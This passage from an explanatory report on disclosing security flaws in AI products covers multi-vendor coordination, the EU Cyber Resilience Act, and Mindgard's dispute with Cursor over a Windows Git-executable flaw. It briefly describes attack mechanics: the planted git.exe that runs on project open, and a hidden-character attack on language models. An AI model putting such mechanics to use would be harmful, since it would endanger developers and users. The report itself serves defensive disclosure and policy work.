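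If many products share the weakness, the first company to publish a fix may show attackers how to attack the others, so the reporter should try to agree on a common disclosure date with the companies. This doesn't always work. OpenAI published three entries for the same type of flaw in its Codex agent on the day Manifold published, crediting three unrelated research groups, while four flaws in other products were still open.

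Reporting a vulnerability to every company involved does not guarantee a fix either. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which academic researchers told several companies that a single hidden character could be used to attack their language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time.

Longpre and colleagues called for standard AI flaw reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), so that a researcher could describe a finding once in a form any company could process. They also called for shared infrastructure to pass reports to every company affected. Piao and colleagues list standard reporting, such "supply-chain relays" and legal protection among the remedies that researchers have called for.

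A standard report would have saved Manifold some work, though each vendor would still have had to reproduce the flaw in its own product. A relay would have helped more if it had also reached developers Manifold did not name, since the firm said it had found the pattern in other agents. The main drawback is that each additional recipient could leak the flaw before it is fixed, so a relay would need to limit early reports to companies that can act on them. Someone would also have to decide which companies those are, and a weakness common to all language models could involve thousands of developers.

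### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will make part of this coordination a legal duty. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market. Under Article 13, a manufacturer must take care that other people's components do not compromise its product. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must report the flaw to whoever makes or maintains that component and also fix it in its own product, so it could not simply tell a researcher to take the finding to its supplier. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation.

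The Act also requires manufacturers to have policies for handling reports from outsiders, which many AI companies lack. These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for most obligations.

One group of duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration in a test account does not trigger these deadlines.

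Whether the Act covers a remotely hosted model depends on who built it and how users reach it. The table is an interpretation of the Act and of the European Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026.

| Arrangement | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Users reach a chatbot only through a website | Usually not |
| The maker of an installed app also built the hosted model it needs | Probably, as part of the app |
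| An installed app calls another company's general-purpose model | Probably not as part of the app, but the app's maker must manage the risk |
| An installed app includes a downloaded model | Probably, as a component |

The second and third rows depend on the Act's definition of remote data processing. Such processing counts as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing. A general-purpose service from another company normally fails that test, according to Sorena's FAQ on the March 2026 draft of the guidance. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a consultancy's summary of the final guidance, says outside dependencies and third-party components instead require due diligence under Article 13. It is less clear whether a developer must also report flaws in a rented model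 to the model's provider, since the reporting duty concerns components "integrated in the product".

The Act probably does not apply to the invented shop's assistant, because the shop built it for its own staff, who use it in a browser. The Act does apply to coding agents that developers install, if companies supply them commercially in the EU. It defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a prompt injection that leaks data, even if the vendor calls the behaviour intended.

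### Mindgard's Cursor disclosure

Cursor's dispute with Mindgard over a Windows flaw shows what can happen when no such duty applies. The flaw involved no language model. When a user opened a project, Cursor looked for the Git program in several places, including the project itself. If an attacker had put a program named Git there, Cursor ran it without asking the user and kept running it at intervals.

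Mindgard found and reported this on 15 December 2025, according to its *Cursor 0day*. Nobody confirmed receipt, so the firm asked publicly for a contact. Cursor's head of security then said an automated step had failed and invited Mindgard to resubmit the report to the company's private bounty programme on HackerOne. The programme closed it as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Requests for updates in February, March and April went unanswered, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*.

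Mindgard published the full details on 14 July 2026, seven months after its first report. It said the flaw was still present in the latest version it had tested. A Cursor spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading, "I can confirm we are addressing this".

Cursor gave its reasons in a forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. It said that customers choose which projects, prompts and tools to bring into Cursor, and that its bounty generally excludes attacks that depend on malicious material already being there. It called this "a shared responsibility model". It also noted that the flaw affected only Windows, and recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode. Cursor accepted responsibility for not answering Mindgard promptly.

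Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* accepts that Cursor may decide what its bounty pays for, but treats customer safety as a separate question. Mindgard argues that users can share responsibility only if the software shows them the decision they are supposed to make, and Cursor showed them nothing. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Several other developer tools had already fixed the same kind of flaw by looking for Git only in trusted locations.

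Mindgard has the stronger argument. Developers routinely open code they haven't reviewed, often in order to review it, and Cursor could make the change without taking anything away from them.

Cursor eventually restricted the sink instead of relying on a user's decision. An August update to its post says that the editor now finds Git by a checked, fixed path and rejects any copy inside the open project. Users need version 3.13.25 or later. Anyone with access to the code can verify the restriction.

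The date of the repair is uncertain. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on 28 July that Cursor had patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published. A customer on Cursor's forum cited press reports in which the company said it had "addressed" the flaw on 13 July. That is hard to reconcile with Mindgard's tests and the spokesperson's description of work in progress. Cursor may have released a partial repair in July and completed it in August, or Mindgard may have tested a slightly older version.

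### After a refusal

A researcher whose report is declined should first find out which fact or rule the vendor based its decision on. If the vendor says the report shows no harm to another person, a test with a second account may answer the objection. In the July case, Cursor objected that Manifold had not shown a way around workspace trust. A further test with workspace trust turned on would have shown whether Cursor was right.

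If the vendor correctly says that another company controls the faulty part, the researcher can send the report to that company. The researcher may want to ask the vendor to identify the part in writing, because the other company may send them back.

An appeal is most useful when the refusal conflicts with the programme's own rules or with something the reviewer could have reproduced. Mindgard's objection in the Cursor case got HackerOne to reopen the report and confirm the flaw, but HackerOne could not make Cursor fix it. Google reversed its decision on Antigravity in 2025 only after Mindgard had published, so that case is weaker evidence that appeals work.

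A national coordinator may get an answer from a vendor that has stopped replying. Under an EU directive, each member country designates a computer security incident response team for this role, and a researcher can ask that team to contact the company. If a manufacturer doesn't tell users in time about a flaw that attackers are exploiting, the Cyber Resilience Act lets these teams warn users directly. A coordinator is more likely to help with a confirmed flaw that puts many people at risk than with a jailbreak or a disputed severity rating.

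Publication is the last option. The researcher should give the vendor a publication date and a draft, and say what the published version will leave out. Some vendors welcome this, and Google says it regularly comments on drafts and helps clarify them. On HackerOne, a researcher who publishes without the company's approval may lose access to the programme and its safe harbour protection.

### Does publication help users more than attackers?

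Mindgard's disclosure gave attackers a method that needed no special skill. Mindgard demonstrated it by renaming the Windows calculator. Anyone planning an attack could have read the disclosure, even though many Cursor users would not have read the warning.

Users who did read it could protect themselves at once. Mindgard advised companies to block programs with that name from running in project folders, and individuals to open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment. Companies needed the file's name to block it, so a vaguer warning would have been less useful. Secrecy would also have protected users less than usual, because the weakness was well known from other tools and someone else could easily have found it.

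How much publication sped up the repair is harder to judge. Cursor did little that Mindgard could see for seven months, then changed the code within weeks of the disclosure. If the July date is right, the prospect of publicity may have been enough to prompt the change. But Cursor has repaired flaws without public pressure. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* describes a finding by security firm Novee that Cursor fixed in February 2026, two months before Novee published it.

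On balance, Mindgard was justified in publishing. HackerOne had confirmed the flaw, the vendor had stopped answering and users had a practical defence. The case for publishing would have been much weaker if users had no such defence.

A researcher can usually protect users from a prompt injection without publishing the working text. Users need to know which product is affected, where the hostile text enters, what it can do and which setting or tool to turn off. Withholding the working text won't stop a skilled attacker, who can write another, but it denies everyone else a ready-made attack. Withholding it also makes the claim harder to check, so the researcher should give the full text to the vendor and, if possible, to a coordinator who can confirm the finding.

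### Advisories, CVE numbers and silent repairs

A public advisory explains which versions are affected, what could have happened and what users should do. A CVE number identifies the flaw in a shared public catalogue, so security teams, news reports and scanning tools can all refer to it the same way. Companies often issue numbers for their own products, but others can too. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) gave Mindgard's finding a number three days after publication and rated it 8.7 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment the same day, noting that a demonstration of the attack was public.

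Cursor's silence caused problems for its own customers. One described them in a forum post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*. The customer's security team had paused use of Cursor when the news broke and would not accept press reports as proof of a fix. The customer's own tests suggested that the attack no longer worked, but Cursor's statement at that point mentioned only Workspace Trust. The customer could not tell whether Cursor had changed the code or was relying on that setting, so it did not know what to recommend.

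Silent repairs also give people on old versions no reason to update, but an attacker can compare two versions of a program and work out what the vendor changed. Developers of similar products don't know to look for the same mistake in their own code, which matters because seven coding agents had the same flaw.

Vendors have some reason to keep quiet for a short time, because details released on the day of a patch help attackers reach people who have not yet installed it. A brief delay deals with that problem, and even a one-line notice that an update fixes a security flaw gives users a reason to install it. When a product runs entirely on the vendor's servers, users have nothing to install, but they may still need to check whether their data leaked. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE number even though its customers did not have to do anything.

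An outsider's entry is a poor substitute for the vendor's, because the vendor knows which versions contain the flaw. VulnCheck's entry for Cursor lists only version 3.2.16 as affected, presumably because that was the version with a documented test, and doesn't give a fixed version. Someone running 3.2.15 could search the catalogue and find no sign of a problem. For the Codex flaws, The Hacker News could list the first and last affected versions of each edition and the version that fixed it.
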